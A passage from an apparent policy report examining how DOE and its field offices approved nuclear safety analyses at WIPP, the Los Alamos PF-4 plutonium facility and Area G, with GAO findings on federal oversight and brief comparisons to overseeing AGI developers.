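The contractor had used the inspections to justify doing without the filters. It then removed the binding requirement for them, and two years later it dropped the accident from Revision 4. Inspections continued, and the contractor cited federal mine safety rules as its reason for assuming they would. But DOE's safety analysis standard does not let contractors count such rules in the unmitigated analysis. The contractor's nuclear safety staff told the board that omitting the accident was a mistake. The scenario was still in the supporting hazard report, but nobody had carried it over. Revision 4 also dropped 15 of the 22 accidents that earlier versions had analysed in detail, without clear justification.

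The contractor also changed the dose calculations in Revision 4. For a short release, new weather and terrain inputs raised the estimated dose to the public by a factor of about 2.4 and barely changed the estimate for workers 100 meters away. The contractor then assumed that every underground release would last two hours, which brought the estimated public dose back to roughly its old value and cut the workers' estimated dose by a factor of about 2.6. It gave no reason for this assumption, which was inconsistent with its own accident scenarios. It treated explosions and spills as instantaneous, and the fires it modeled would generally burn for no more than 20 to 30 minutes. The board concluded that Revision 4 probably underestimated the dose to both groups.

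The roof had not fallen, although the board's first report presumed that a roof bolt or a partial collapse had broken one or more containers. Inspectors found signs of a possible fire when they examined the mine on April 30, 2014, according to the Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations of the February 14, 2014, Radiological Release* (2015), and the second phase of the investigation traced the release to the reaction in the drum. The omission of a roof fall from the safety basis still mattered, because including it would have been a reason to give the filters a higher classification. Filters work in much the same way whatever has opened the drum, whereas weekly roof inspections could do nothing about a chemical reaction.

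The contractor had considered accidents of this size. Its supporting hazard report covered more than 650 scenarios, including a rapid fire inside a waste container, and some involved larger releases than the board estimated for the February accident. The board thought it likely that the hazard evaluation covered that accident. The analysis went wrong mainly in identifying controls for the hazards, where the contractor had not even listed the monitors and filters among the protections available.

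The board found no violation of the technical safety requirements connected to the release, and the contractor had recorded none in the previous three years. An official who checked only whether the contractor was working within its approved limits would have found nothing wrong on the day of the accident.

### Errors in the federal review

The Carlsbad Field Office approved Revisions 2, 3 and 4 with safety evaluation reports in which it summarized the major changes and said it agreed with them, but gave little technical explanation. The reviewers did not notice that the contractor had lowered the estimated frequency of a roof fall in Revision 3 or removed the accident from active panels in Revision 4, so they explained neither change. The office also accepted the two-hour release without giving a reason.

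Unofficial copies of the reviewers' comments show that they challenged some of the major changes, but the recorded answers do not explain why the office accepted those changes. The board had to use unofficial copies because the field office could find only a small part of its official review file for Revision 4 and could not produce the files for the other two revisions. Without those records, a later reviewer could not have learned which arguments had persuaded the office or whether they still held.

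Staffing explains part of this. From about 2010, the person who led safety basis reviews had a different main job, overseeing radiation protection. The manager who signed the approvals relied on a senior technical adviser, but after that adviser retired in 2010, neither the successor nor the staff who filled the role case by case from 2011 were qualified in nuclear safety. The field office did have at least one qualified specialist, and a contractor's expert to help with the reviews.

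The reviewers also had little direct knowledge of the mine. Entry records for the previous year showed that many of the field office's technical staff had been underground only a few times, sometimes with a tour group. The office had not completed several evaluations on schedule, including those of the ventilation, the air monitors and the nuclear safety program. In a survey, 59 percent of the office's staff who responded answered between "somewhat" and "yes" when asked whether people at work were afraid to raise problems. Several staff members told the board that both federal and contractor managers did not welcome negative findings.

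DOE headquarters had delegated approval authority to the field office in late 2009, and the board said the safety analysis began to decline then. The delegation may have contributed to that decline, but it cannot explain the downgrading of the underground ventilation system, which came a year earlier. Headquarters had a chance to catch the downgrade in late 2009, when it sent a team to assess the ventilation systems. The team agreed that the underground system was properly classed as safety significant, while the new analysis, which had already downgraded it, was coming into use.

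Headquarters also controlled the money and staff. In 2012 the field office asked for more people, including oversight staff, and headquarters said none were available. Several headquarters officials told the board that they influenced WIPP's resources, but few said they were responsible for whether those resources were adequate. The board criticized headquarters for failing to make the field office correct problems that reviewers had found repeatedly. Neither the contractor, the field office nor headquarters identified the bypass dampers as a weakness in any of the revisions.

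### Departures from approved practice

Some of the failures were lapses in arrangements that the safety basis relied on. The technical safety requirements called for reviews and audits, but for several years neither Nuclear Waste Partnership nor its predecessor had formally assessed how it prepared its safety documents. The board also found that more than 30 emergency lights in one building had been out of order for up to two years, and that 12 of the 40 mine telephones it tested did not work. The Department of Energy's *Phase II Accident Investigation Board Briefing* (2015) lists maintenance, emergency management and radiation protection among the programs the board judged ineffective.

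The board also questioned how the contractor decided which changes needed federal approval. About 20 contractor employees could evaluate a possible unreviewed safety question, and only five of them belonged to the nuclear safety group. That group's members knew the assumptions behind the analysis best, but the field office had approved a procedure that let an evaluator conclude, without consulting them, that a change did not need DOE's approval. The field office had left no formal explanation for approving the procedure.

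The board found that the contractor's evaluations of its recovery work showed a lack of understanding of the process, including incomplete answers about which accidents a proposed action might affect. In late February, the contractor evaluated a plan to seal the leaking dampers with foam. Workers sealed the dampers on March 6, but two days later, while they were filling the space between them, the foam unexpectedly gave off so much heat that they had to stop and call emergency responders.

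The failure at Los Alamos was in preparing the waste. The laboratory had packaged its nitrate salt wastes between 1979 and 2007 and later treated them again for disposal, according to World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators*. In its second report, the board blamed shortcomings in contractor and federal processes and concluded that the release was preventable. Bryan (2015), covering the report for a news agency, listed poor management, safety lapses and a lack of proper procedures.

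Within DOE, Los Alamos belongs to the NNSA and WIPP belongs to the Office of Environmental Management. The board found fault with both. WIPP's safety analysis assumed that every container met the repository's acceptance criteria. This division of work was reasonable, since WIPP could hardly repeat every laboratory's analysis of its own waste. But it meant that the Carlsbad field office was approving a safety basis that depended on how people at Los Alamos, outside its authority, had packed a drum.

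A contractor-run AGI program could have the same weakness if one firm trained a model and another deployed it. The official approving the deployment would rely on the first firm's account of what had gone into the model. The filters at WIPP provided protection that did not depend on such an account being true, but the approved analysis took no credit for them.

### Recovery

The release closed the federal government's only underground nuclear waste repository indefinitely. While it was shut, the contractor had to keep the ventilation in filtration mode and could not handle waste underground. The contractor proposed to recover in stages and to get the field office's approval for the controls at each stage. The field office therefore kept its authority to approve controls during the recovery, although the board had just found its reviews inadequate.

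The board called on the contractor to commission an independent assessment of Revision 4 and to rewrite the hazard and accident analyses to meet DOE's standards. It also told the contractor to reconsider the classification of the air monitors and the underground ventilation, and write operating requirements to match. WIPP resumed placing waste underground in January 2017, almost three years after the release, with a revised safety basis.

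## Facility records: approving the plutonium safety basis at Los Alamos

Since 2009, DOE, its contractors and the DNFSB have argued about what would happen if an earthquake started a fire at PF-4, the Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Workers at this category 2 facility make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. According to DNFSB (2025), no other DOE facility can process large quantities of plutonium in many forms, and DOE is expanding PF-4 to make at least 30 pits a year. Triad National Security runs the laboratory, and NNSA's Los Alamos Field Office approves PF-4's safety basis.

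### The earthquake problem, 2009–2022

In October 2009 the board sent DOE a formal recommendation on PF-4. According to the safety basis then in force, an earthquake could expose the public to very large radiation doses, even with the safety controls taken into account. Workers at PF-4 handle plutonium in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. An earthquake could damage gloveboxes and start fires, and hot gas from the fires would push plutonium particles out of the building.

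In its July 2010 plan, DOE committed to upgrading the ventilation to survive an earthquake. Working fans keep the pressure inside a building lower than outside, so air leaks in rather than out, and the air that leaves goes through filters. DOE calls this active confinement and named it the preferred design in its facility safety order. Passive confinement relies on the building to hold in most of the particles. DOE thought that upgrading the whole ventilation system would be prohibitively expensive, but that upgrading one subsystem might be enough.

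DOE strengthened the outer building to withstand an earthquake of a size that engineers expect about once in 2,500 years. In 2015 the laboratory reinforced the stands under the gloveboxes that may hold molten plutonium, which could start a fire. The board closed its recommendation in 2017 but noted that work remained.

Work on the ventilation made less progress. In 2016 DOE replaced the upgrade project, which had its own budget line, with a series of smaller projects paid for from operating funds. In 2020 it told the board that it remained committed to active confinement. But in March 2022 the NNSA administrator wrote that the planned upgrades would not bring the ventilation up to safety class. Passive confinement, previously the interim arrangement, became the long-term strategy.

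DOE gave up its plan's main commitment on ventilation almost twelve years after making it. The administrator decided this two years before Triad submitted a new safety analysis, so the field office's reviewers received a document whose basic approach their own headquarters had already settled.

### From draft to approval, 2024–2026

In April 2024, Triad submitted a draft of the first safety analysis for PF-4 written to the 2014 edition of DOE-STD-3009, meant to replace one written to the 1994 edition. A revision followed in May 2025. According to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending August 15, 2025* (2025), the field office sent Triad formal comments in early August and asked for a corrected version by December.

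The DNFSB's staff completed their own review on August 11, and the board, which then had only two of its five seats filled, sent it to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on October 10. The field office had already sent its comments to Triad by then, but the staff had raised their concerns during the review. The field office agreed to include almost half of the staff's comments in its list.

The field office approved the new safety basis in February 2026 with conditions, most of which concerned fire protection and related topics, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 20, 2026* (2026). Triad then had 60 days to submit a plan to implement the safety basis. The plan it issued in April runs for about a year, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). In May, Triad sent the field office a revision intended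 to meet the conditions and make the changes the office had directed.

Approval took about 22 months from the first draft, far longer than AI developers usually take between models. Implementation adds another year, so the most complicated new controls will not be fully in force until about three years after the draft. PF-4 has kept operating in the meantime, largely under the older analysis.

### The board's technical objections

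The new analysis is the first to count the sprinklers as a safety class system. DOE upgraded and tested the system, which should now survive an earthquake. Triad calculates that the sprinklers will open within about three minutes and cool the fire, leaving less hot gas to drive plutonium out of the room. With the sprinklers and the other controls, the calculated dose to the public from a fire after an earthquake falls from 257 rem to about 7 rem. DOE's guideline is 25 rem, about three and a half times that estimate.

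Much of the dispute concerns the leak path factor, the share of airborne particles that gets out of the building. The DNFSB staff compared PF-4 with two facilities that rely on filters:

| Facility | What the analysis relies on | Leak path factor |
|---|---|---|
| H-Canyon, Savannah River | Sand filter | 0.0011 |
| Building 332, Livermore | Two stages of filters, with the ventilation running | 0.000002 |
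| PF-4, first floor after an earthquake | The building and its sprinklers | 0.0156 to 0.0674 |

Triad's figures are much less optimistic than the other two, but they depend on many more assumptions. A filter's performance is fairly easy to measure, whereas leakage from a damaged building depends on the fire, the wind and the people evacuating. Estimates that rely on filters also need assumptions, as WIPP's leaking dampers showed. Livermore's analysis covers that risk by assuming everything escapes if the ventilation is unavailable.

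Triad calculated the leak path factors for fires from a single arrangement of open doors, standing walls and failed gloveboxes. The staff pointed out that PF-4's interior walls might not survive the earthquake and that different doors might be open. Triad's analysts ran several of these cases and concluded that their original arrangement was generally more pessimistic. They also said that deliberate overestimates elsewhere in the analysis would outweigh most errors of this kind. For example, they generally assume that the plutonium is already airborne throughout the laboratory when the fire starts. The staff acknowledged these arguments but could imagine many other arrangements that would leak more. They wanted Triad to document its assumptions properly before weighing them against each other. Until it does, an official cannot check whether the overestimates are larger than the underestimates.

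To estimate the size of a fire, engineers walked through the laboratories, recorded groups of chairs, desks and other objects, and modeled the group in each room that would burn most fiercely. But the draft set no binding limit on what workers could add to a room later. The staff had often seen combustible trash left for long periods where the laboratory's rules forbid it. They also noted that an earthquake could start several fires at once, or shift objects so that a fire could spread from one group to the next. Triad answered that it already had a program for controlling combustibles, and that the sprinklers still worked with three times the fuel, a large margin, though in only one scenario. The staff recommended writing limits on combustibles into the technical safety requirements. At WIPP, the contractor had likewise relied on roof inspections after they were no longer a binding requirement.

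Fires in PF-4's gloveboxes have since given more reason to doubt informal controls. Most of the gloveboxes have no automatic fire suppression. Since about 2017, the laboratory has relied instead on detailed evaluations by fire protection experts. In June 2026 the DNFSB's resident inspectors counted four preventable glovebox fires since January 2023 in work that had not been adequately evaluated. In three of them, the laboratory had made changes to the work that added fire hazards, and nobody had evaluated those changes. The fires do not test the earthquake analysis, but they happened under normal conditions, when such controls should be easiest to follow.

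The staff also thought Triad expected too much of the sprinklers. Analysts normally assume that ordinary sprinklers stop a fire from growing, but in Triad's model the fire shrank quickly once they opened. Triad assumed that almost all of the water would absorb heat, although some would pool on the floor, and it paid too little attention to fires under objects that block the spray. Triad replied that the system met the design standard for buildings with far more to burn and that the spray would miss few places. Triad had already modeled fires with half the water, and the staff suggested using those results to recalculate the leak path factor. The reviewers would then have had a number to compare with the guideline instead of relying on judgement.

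Triad used several computer programs in sequence to model the fire, the movement of particles through the building, the wind around it and the spread of the plume. It validated its use of the wind program by modeling air flowing past a simple cube. The results matched published measurements on the front face and came within about 10 percent elsewhere. That error is small compared with a margin of three and a half times. But PF-4 has a more complicated shape than a cube and is surrounded by other buildings, and errors can compound as results pass from one program to the next. Triad had not calculated how large the combined error might be, though its analysts agreed that they could improve the transfers between programs.

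The last group of objections concerned how much plutonium becomes airborne in particles small enough to inhale. The approved analysis that the staff reviewed in 2022 used a fraction of 0.002 for plutonium solution in an ordinary fire, assuming that the liquid boils. For a fire after an earthquake it used 0.00003, about one sixty-seventh as much, assuming that the liquid spills first and heats up without boiling. The staff said Triad should assume the worse sequence, in which the liquid stays in its container and boils, but the new draft kept the lower figure. The difference is much larger than the overall margin, although it affects only the plutonium in solution.

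For material that might both spill and burn, Triad used the larger of the spill and fire release fractions instead of combining them. For salt solutions, the fractions are 0.0001 for a spill and 0.00003 for a fire, so combining them would increase the release by about 30 percent. Triad and the field office said there was no technical basis for combining the fractions, because the experiments behind them had not tested a spill and a fire together. The staff replied that other DOE safety analyses routinely combine them and that a 2021 DOE standard includes instructions for doing so.

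The federal reviewers sided with the contractor on that point. Their response to most of the other objections is less clear. The field office adopted almost half of the staff's comments, which required Triad to answer them formally but not to accept them. The conditions of February 2026 dealt mainly with fire protection, so they may cover the staff's objections about combustibles and sprinklers, but the board's weekly report does not list the conditions. The board's accounts of the approval give no sign that the field office reconsidered the choice of passive confinement.

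The staff concluded that the overall strategy included an adequate set of controls for the plant, but that parts of the analysis were too optimistic or poorly justified. In a harsher letter, the board told the secretary that the analysis depended on assumptions that "cannot be technically verified". If so, approval depends on the reviewers' judgement about those assumptions, and better equipment would make protection less dependent on that judgement.

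### Delayed upgrades

Much of that equipment is late. When the DNFSB staff reported in August 2025, the laboratory had paused or delayed buying more earthquake-resistant fans and replacing a diesel generator because of funding problems. It had also put off replacing an obsolete backup power supply, although much of the equipment for that job was already at Los Alamos. It had not finished replacing the fire alarm system.

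PF-4's sprinklers draw water from a loop shared with non-nuclear buildings, whose pipes might break in an earthquake and drain water from the system. The laboratory had expected to separate PF-4's supply in 2026 but ran into problems with the route of the new pipes. Until it finishes, workers would have to go outside after an earthquake and close a series of valves by hand. Part of the benefit that the analysis attributes to an engineered system therefore depends on what workers do during an emergency.

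Some projects have moved faster. After discussions with the board's staff, the laboratory decided to install earthquake-resistant emergency lights along the main escape routes, because the time workers take to leave affects how long the doors stay open. By August 2025 it had installed more than half of them. It was also working on a second backup power supply and had reported progress on a concrete pad for new fans.

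DOE's approval of the safety basis does not cover the schedule for these projects. The laboratory tracks many of them in a document that it updates every year but DOE does not formally approve. In its October letter, the board asked DOE for a briefing within 12 months and then every year until all the listed projects are complete.

The earthquake that the analysis must consider has also changed. Early in 2026 the field office approved a new study of earthquake hazards at the site, replacing one from 2009. In May, according to the DNFSB's inspectors, Triad still had to incorporate the results into its safety documents. The safety basis approved three months earlier would therefore need revision.

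### The authorization for heat source plutonium

PF-4 also handles heat source plutonium, mostly plutonium-238, which is unsuitable for pits but gives off enough heat to power spacecraft. This material accounts for much of the facility's safety risk. Many of the gloveboxes known to be too weak to meet earthquake requirements are used for it. To compensate, the laboratory limits how much each glovebox may hold.

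DOE wanted PF-4 to receive and repackage large amounts of this plutonium from Idaho National Laboratory. The analysis found that some earthquake accidents could give the public very high radiation doses even with controls taken into account, and that the existing safety class controls could not reduce those doses. DOE headquarters had to accept the risk in a special document because the field office's normal approval was not enough. The safety evaluation report is dated March 2024. In granting the approval, DOE called for closer checks on combustibles during this work, consistent with the board's 2022 advice.

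A different problem then interrupted the work late in 2025, when a container suddenly lost pressure as workers were cutting it open. The release forced plutonium under nearby equipment, and workers found the fragments in February 2026. The laboratory was still not accepting this material from Idaho, and would not until it had a way to prevent such releases, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026).

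In March the field office approved a revised safety document that relaxed one of the required checks. According to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026), the office directed Triad to make clear that the check must continue until the material is no longer in a condition that could cause the worst pressurized release.

### What DOE's own assessors found

DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments examined PF-4 between May and July 2025 and published its results in May 2026 as *Independent Assessment of Safety System Management at Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The assessors judged the older analysis, which the field office had approved and under which PF-4 was then operating, so their criticisms do not automatically apply to the analysis approved in February.

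Two of their four findings concerned the earthquake accident. The analysis assumed a single fire in a single room, although Triad itself had calculated that several fires were nearly as likely as one. It also ignored how nearby buildings affect the wind, which could draw more air out of PF-4. The assessors concluded that the dose to the public could exceed 25 rem even with the controls working. They also criticized the assumption that all ventilation would be off after an earthquake. If the supply fans kept running while the exhaust fans stopped, more plutonium could escape, and the safety basis contained no control to prevent this.

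The other findings concerned Triad's engineering and its investigation of faults. For example, Triad had no calculation showing that a backup battery would still provide enough voltage at the end of its life. The assessors had reported similar engineering problems in 2022, but Triad rated that finding low in significance and so did not analyse the causes. After 23 corrective actions, the assessors still considered the problem unresolved.

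Alongside its criticisms, the assessment found that the systems it examined were in the right safety classes and that the laboratory generally ran and maintained them as required. It also judged federal oversight of them generally effective. But a single federal engineer covered all 17 active safety systems in the area around PF-4 and served as the field office's expert on electrical safety. In May 2026 the field office had about 75 percent of its planned staff and expected to lose more people, many of them from safety oversight. The DNFSB's inspectors added that the staffing plan itself did not reflect the increased pace of work.

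One part of DOE thus found serious weaknesses in an analysis that another part had approved. The assessors examined the basis for the calculation, which the original reviewers evidently had either not examined or not pursued. Their criticism overlapped with that of the board, whose staff had found that the new draft still did not consider several groups of objects catching fire at once.

### Area G and operation under repeated patches

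Temporary approvals accumulated at Area G, a waste site at the same laboratory. It is a category 2 facility run by another contractor, N3B, for DOE's Office of Environmental Management. Summers (2025), the DNFSB's acting chairman, sent the energy secretary a staff report on the site's safety basis. Between January 2020 and March 2022, N3B declared 24 potential inadequacies in the safety analysis and positive unreviewed safety question determinations. DOE responded by approving six justifications for continued operations, which together added 49 controls.

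Most of the new controls were administrative, meaning they depended on people following procedures. The process evidently brought flaws to DOE's attention, but it left workers with six sets of temporary rules on top of an outdated analysis. In August 2022 the board urged DOE to replace the old safety basis quickly.

N3B submitted a new safety analysis in July 2024, and DOE approved it less than four months later, with nine conditions and nine directed changes. DOE's priority was to stop operating under several justifications at once, so the analysis covered the site as it was, without major physical improvements. For one fire scenario, administrative controls alone, such as limits on the material stored and on gasoline and diesel fuel, reduced the calculated dose to the public from 188 rem to 18.2 rem.

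The board's staff objected that N3B had given too little reason for preferring such rules to equipment. N3B had argued that Area G's remaining life was too short to justify new sprinklers or ventilation. The staff answered that cleanup there could continue for the foreseeable future. DOE's reviewers accepted the dose because they considered the rest of the analysis pessimistic enough. The staff checked and agreed that the analysis contained additional pessimistic assumptions, but they still wanted DOE to consider engineered systems before it allowed more hazardous work.

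Area G was still running under its old interim safety basis in May 2026, even though DOE had approved a new one. The reviewers had been quick, but N3B found that it needed to make the new document easier to use, and DOE told it to submit a revision by the end of March 2026. N3B met that date but resubmitted the document in June, after making minor edits and removing a section on preparations for excavating buried waste. According to the DNFSB's inspectors, N3B planned to put the safety basis into effect by the end of September 2026, almost two years after DOE's first approval. The new analysis also did not cover some urgent work.

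### Federal leverage and the demand for pits

The field office returned the PF-4 analysis with comments in August 2025 and attached conditions when it approved the corrected version. In the meantime, PF-4 kept operating under its old safety basis. Because pit production continues while an analysis is revised, officials can ask for changes more easily, but the contractor is under less pressure to make those changes quickly. By February 2026, refusing approval would have left PF-4 with an older analysis that DOE's own assessors had found deficient, so approval with conditions was a defensible choice.

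Officials had more leverage when the contractor needed permission for something new. PF-4 could not have accepted the large shipments of heat source plutonium without the special authorization, and DOE used the occasion to obtain closer control of combustibles. The new PF-4 safety basis offered a similar opportunity because it lowered the earthquake requirements for most gloveboxes, though not for those that protect the public in the main accidents. In March, Triad told the field office that it would apply the relaxed requirements early. It left new controls and other complicated changes to the last phase of its plan. An official could have made early use of the relaxed requirements conditional on early progress on the new controls, but the board's reports don't mention such a condition.

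Triad gave pit production as a reason for moving early, since it was replacing many old gloveboxes and the change would save effort. This is the most direct evidence that the demand for pits affected the safety basis. Congress created that demand by requiring DOE to make more pits. Defense Daily reported that Triad began moving PF-4 to round-the-clock operation in 2025 because it considered this necessary for the pit mission. Expanding pit production also has some safety benefits, because new gloveboxes meet earthquake requirements that many old ones do not.

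In April 2026 the field office, on advice from NNSA headquarters, told Triad not to use the 2025 edition of a fire standard for radioactive materials. The new edition would require PF-4 to keep spontaneously combustible materials in an atmosphere that does not support fire. NNSA said this would greatly increase the burden on processes with a long safety record. It suspended use of the edition until it had studied the matter, which may prove right but leaves the stricter rule unapplied in the meantime.

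Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, argues in *LANL Prioritizes Plutonium “Pit” Bomb Core Production Over Safety* that NNSA's decision to abandon active confinement proves the agency puts production first. The group notes that the budget for pit production at Los Alamos was due to rise by 15 percent to $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2026. This increase gives the argument some support, because several of the delayed safety projects were short of money. But the budget does not show why NNSA made its decision in 2022, and the agency's stated reason was the scale of the upgrades required.

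The field office did not stop PF-4's operations in any of these disputes. The broadest halt came from the contractor, Triad, which paused all plutonium infrastructure work in the area in March 2026 because of failures in work control and training, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 27, 2026* (2026). Shutting PF-4 would be a much larger step for a federal official, because it is the only plant now making pits. DOE has chosen Savannah River as a second production site, but until that site can make pits, closing PF-4 would also stop a program that Congress has ordered DOE to expand.

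## Reviews by outside overseers: how well federal officials check the contractor

WIPP and PF-4 are two of roughly 200 facilities, and investigators examined both because something had gone wrong or might. Outside reviewers have also examined federal oversight across the whole complex and found weaknesses that recur from site to site. Their findings do not show what share of safety bases officials approved when they should have refused, because reviewers look for defects, usually where they expect to find them, and seldom write up sound approvals.

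One review, now old, did survey all the DOE facilities that needed an approved safety basis. Congress's auditors, by then called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published it as *Nuclear Safety* (2008).

### A survey of 205 facilities

GAO ran its own survey because DOE's database was out of date and listed more facilities than the site offices said they had. Between December 2007 and February 2008, it sent a questionnaire to the 34 federal officials who oversaw the facilities, and all of them answered. They reported on 205 facilities, 152 of them in category 2.

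Of the 205 facilities, 31 had no approved safety basis that met the 2001 rule, although contractors had been due to submit one by April 2003. Ten of the 31 were still developing their first safety basis, and seven of those ten had an approved preliminary one. The other 21 had old documents that nobody had updated to meet the new requirements. One of these was a Los Alamos chemistry and metallurgy building operating under a 1998 safety basis. In October 2007 the DNFSB had warned that the building posed significant risks to workers and the public, partly because it lacked a robust structure to confine a release.

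About half of the 31 were at Idaho National Laboratory, and they provide the survey's best evidence on the quality of federal review. Officials had approved the Idaho safety bases in 2001. A different DOE program office took over the laboratory in 2004 and a new contractor arrived in 2005, and together they found that the analyses behind the approvals were inadequate. The timing suggests that the people who had accepted the analyses were not well placed to find the faults in them. DOE did not expect to finish correcting the analyses until 2012.

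Sixty-seven facilities, almost a third, were also operating under at least one temporary approval, called a justification for continued operations. DOE's guidance says these should have a short, predetermined life, but officials expected them to last an average of 930 days, or about two and a half years. For 27 of them, officials gave no end date. In April 2007 the DNFSB had complained that each site had its own way of approving these justifications, and that none of the processes it reviewed was rigorous enough for an important change to a safety basis. The problem recurred in the 2020s at Area G, where temporary rules accumulated.

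The officials also reported that in the year or so since January 2007, contractors had identified at least one potential inadequacy in the safety analysis at 56 facilities. At 40 of them, at least one of these turned out to be an unreviewed safety question. The figures are ambiguous because a contractor that looks harder will report more flaws, but they do show that approved analyses often still contained errors.

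GAO's survey measured whether a facility had an approved safety basis that met the rule, not whether the analysis was sound. A facility like WIPP in 2014, whose approved analysis was badly flawed, would have counted as compliant. The answers also came from the officials responsible for the oversight, who had little reason to exaggerate its defects.

### Who checks the field offices

GAO mainly examined DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security (HSS), then the department's only safety office independent of the programs running the facilities. It judged HSS on its independence, expertise, ability to review sites and get problems fixed, enforcement, and openness to the public, and found shortcomings in all five. The Office of Enterprise Assessments now does HSS's inspection and enforcement work.

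Program officials, who also had a mission to accomplish and a budget to keep to, approved safety bases without HSS. HSS saw only a sample of the documents when it inspected a site. It had no staff at the sites because DOE had withdrawn the representatives of HSS's predecessor in 1999 as redundant. In the previous five years, HSS and its predecessor had not inspected eight of the 22 sites that had held a category 1, 2 or 3 facility during that period. DOE answered that some sites were nearly cleaned up and not worth inspecting. GAO pointed out that the Office of River Protection at Hanford, in Washington State, had four operating nuclear facilities and had received one inspection since 1995, while Rocky Flats had received three during its cleanup.

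When HSS found a problem, it generally waited until its next inspection to check whether the repair had worked. The wait was about three years at the sites with the most facilities and six at smaller ones. Penalties did not reliably stop repeat offences. Nine of the 25 most frequently cited kinds of violation were at least as common in 2007 as in 2005.

GAO recommended that HSS review the safety basis of every new facility and major modification, track the status of the others, spend more time at the sites, strengthen enforcement and publish its unclassified appraisals. DOE generally agreed with three of the five recommendations. It rejected the independent safety basis reviews and the greater presence at sites as expensive, redundant and counterproductive. The deputy secretary called the draft report "fundamentally flawed" because GAO had examined one office in isolation. He argued that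 the people who manage the work must also be accountable for its safety, and said DOE had strengthened their oversight by posting its own representatives and safety system engineers at the facilities.

DOE's complaint is partly fair, because GAO did not assess how well the field offices reviewed safety analyses and so could not show that they reviewed them badly. But a second check was still needed, because the representatives at the facilities also had to help the program meet its goals at a reasonable cost, and nobody outside the program had to examine an analysis before an official approved it. Under this arrangement, WIPP's field office approved the worst revisions to the plant's safety analysis between 2011 and 2013.

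By then DOE was also revising its safety rules, and in 2012 GAO reported that DOE had cut its safety directives from 80 to 42. According to Safety+Health's *Better analysis of DOE safety reforms needed, GAO says*, GAO found that the benefits were unclear and that the reforms had not fully addressed concerns about quality assurance, safety culture and federal oversight. GAO asked DOE to analyse the costs and benefits, and DOE agreed. These cuts were a precedent for the August 2026 revisions.

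### The supply of qualified reviewers

Even a well-designed review needs people who can challenge a contractor's engineers, and DOE has been short of them for decades. The DNFSB raised the problem in its first report to Congress in 1991. By 2008 DOE's inspector general had moved staffing from a "watch list" to its list of the department's main challenges, because the workforce was ageing and shrinking.

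GAO reported that one of HSS's predecessors at headquarters had employed more than 20 experts who helped review safety bases. When DOE created HSS in 2006, it moved many of these positions to the program offices and none to HSS. The new office also had trouble filling the posts it kept. Its inspection branch had 12 of a planned 14 nuclear safety specialists, and its enforcement branch had three of a planned five. About 56 percent of the staff would be eligible for early retirement by the end of fiscal year 2009, although a senior official expected only 5 or 6 percent to leave each year.

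HSS filled the gaps with staff from its other branches, contractors and people from the program offices. Contractors can bring skills that the government lacks, and DOE considered the mix judicious. But an inspector borrowed from a program office may be judging colleagues. And if the government hires experts to question its contractor, it needs someone on its own staff who can tell whether those experts are right. WIPP's field office had such an expert and still accepted a flawed analysis.

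Field offices do most of the safety basis reviews. GAO did not count their reviewers in its survey, but it did establish what authority the offices had. Of 16 site offices, eight could approve a new safety basis for both category 2 and category 3 facilities, three for only one of the two categories, and five for neither. Most could also lower a facility's hazard category. Officials at six sites had seen at least one facility drop below category 3 within about a year, which removed it from the safety basis requirements.

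DOE began reorganising its workforce in 2025, and nobody outside the department has been able to establish how this affected its capacity to conduct reviews. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) asked for a briefing every six months on how DOE would keep its safety oversight adequate and independent during the changes, with the first due by August 25. The Board's January 2026 report to Congress said that DOE had not scheduled the first briefing (DNFSB, 2026). DOE had still not answered the request in July 2026. The Los Alamos field office was short of staff in 2026, but that site may not be typical.

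In 2008 DOE and the DNFSB were competing for nuclear engineers with the NRC, which regulates commercial plants, and with a reviving nuclear power industry. A federal office reviewing AGI systems would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversaw.

### Why DOE still approves its own facilities

In 1995, a DOE advisory committee recommended a more drastic remedy than a stronger internal office. It wanted an existing outside agency, either the NRC or an enlarged and restructured DNFSB, to regulate all aspects of nuclear safety at DOE. During the transition, DOE's internal safety office would immediately take over the approval of safety bases from the programs. The committee was also uneasy about the existing DNFSB because the board was not subject to the checks that apply when the NRC regulates a licensee.

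DOE and the NRC then tested the idea by having NRC staff simulate regulating three DOE sites, starting in October 1997. The staff judged a facility at each site against the standards they would expect it to meet. They reported in July 1999 that the NRC's existing rules could handle most of the technical, policy and regulatory issues. The commission thought outside regulation would end the conflict of interest, encourage a safety culture like that of commercial plants, and leave DOE free to concentrate on its missions.

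That same year DOE decided not to seek the legislation, having concluded that the gain in safety would be minimal compared with the cost. It estimated that the transition would cost $6 million to $13.5 million for one spent fuel basin at Savannah River, plus $1.5 million to $3.2 million a year. The NRC replied that the cost would be far lower because few facilities or procedures would have to change, and that DOE might save money by reducing its own oversight.

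Neither side had a reliable estimate for the whole complex. A DOE working group calculated in 1996 that the NRC would need 1,000 to 1,600 more employees, at a cost of $15 million to $200 million. The lower figure is at most $15,000 per employee, which could hardly have covered their salaries.

The DNFSB sided with DOE in a November 1998 report that Congress had requested, arguing that outside regulation of the weapons sites might harm national security and would probably cost more than it was worth. The board had a stake in this, since a regulator would have taken over much of its work, but it also knew the weapons plants better than the NRC did. DOE has since added that its facilities differ too much from one another and from power reactors for the NRC's methods to suit them. It also points out that the NRC has had failures, citing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, where severe corrosion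 went undetected for years.

In 2003 Congress had the NRC audit ten DOE science laboratories, and the commission again concluded that it could regulate them within its existing system. The audits did not settle the argument, because laboratories that work with accelerators and small radiation sources have little in common with a plutonium plant, and the objections about secrecy and unusual processes mostly concerned the weapons sites. GAO had allowed for this difference by suggesting that the civilian laboratories go first and the defense facilities follow in stages.

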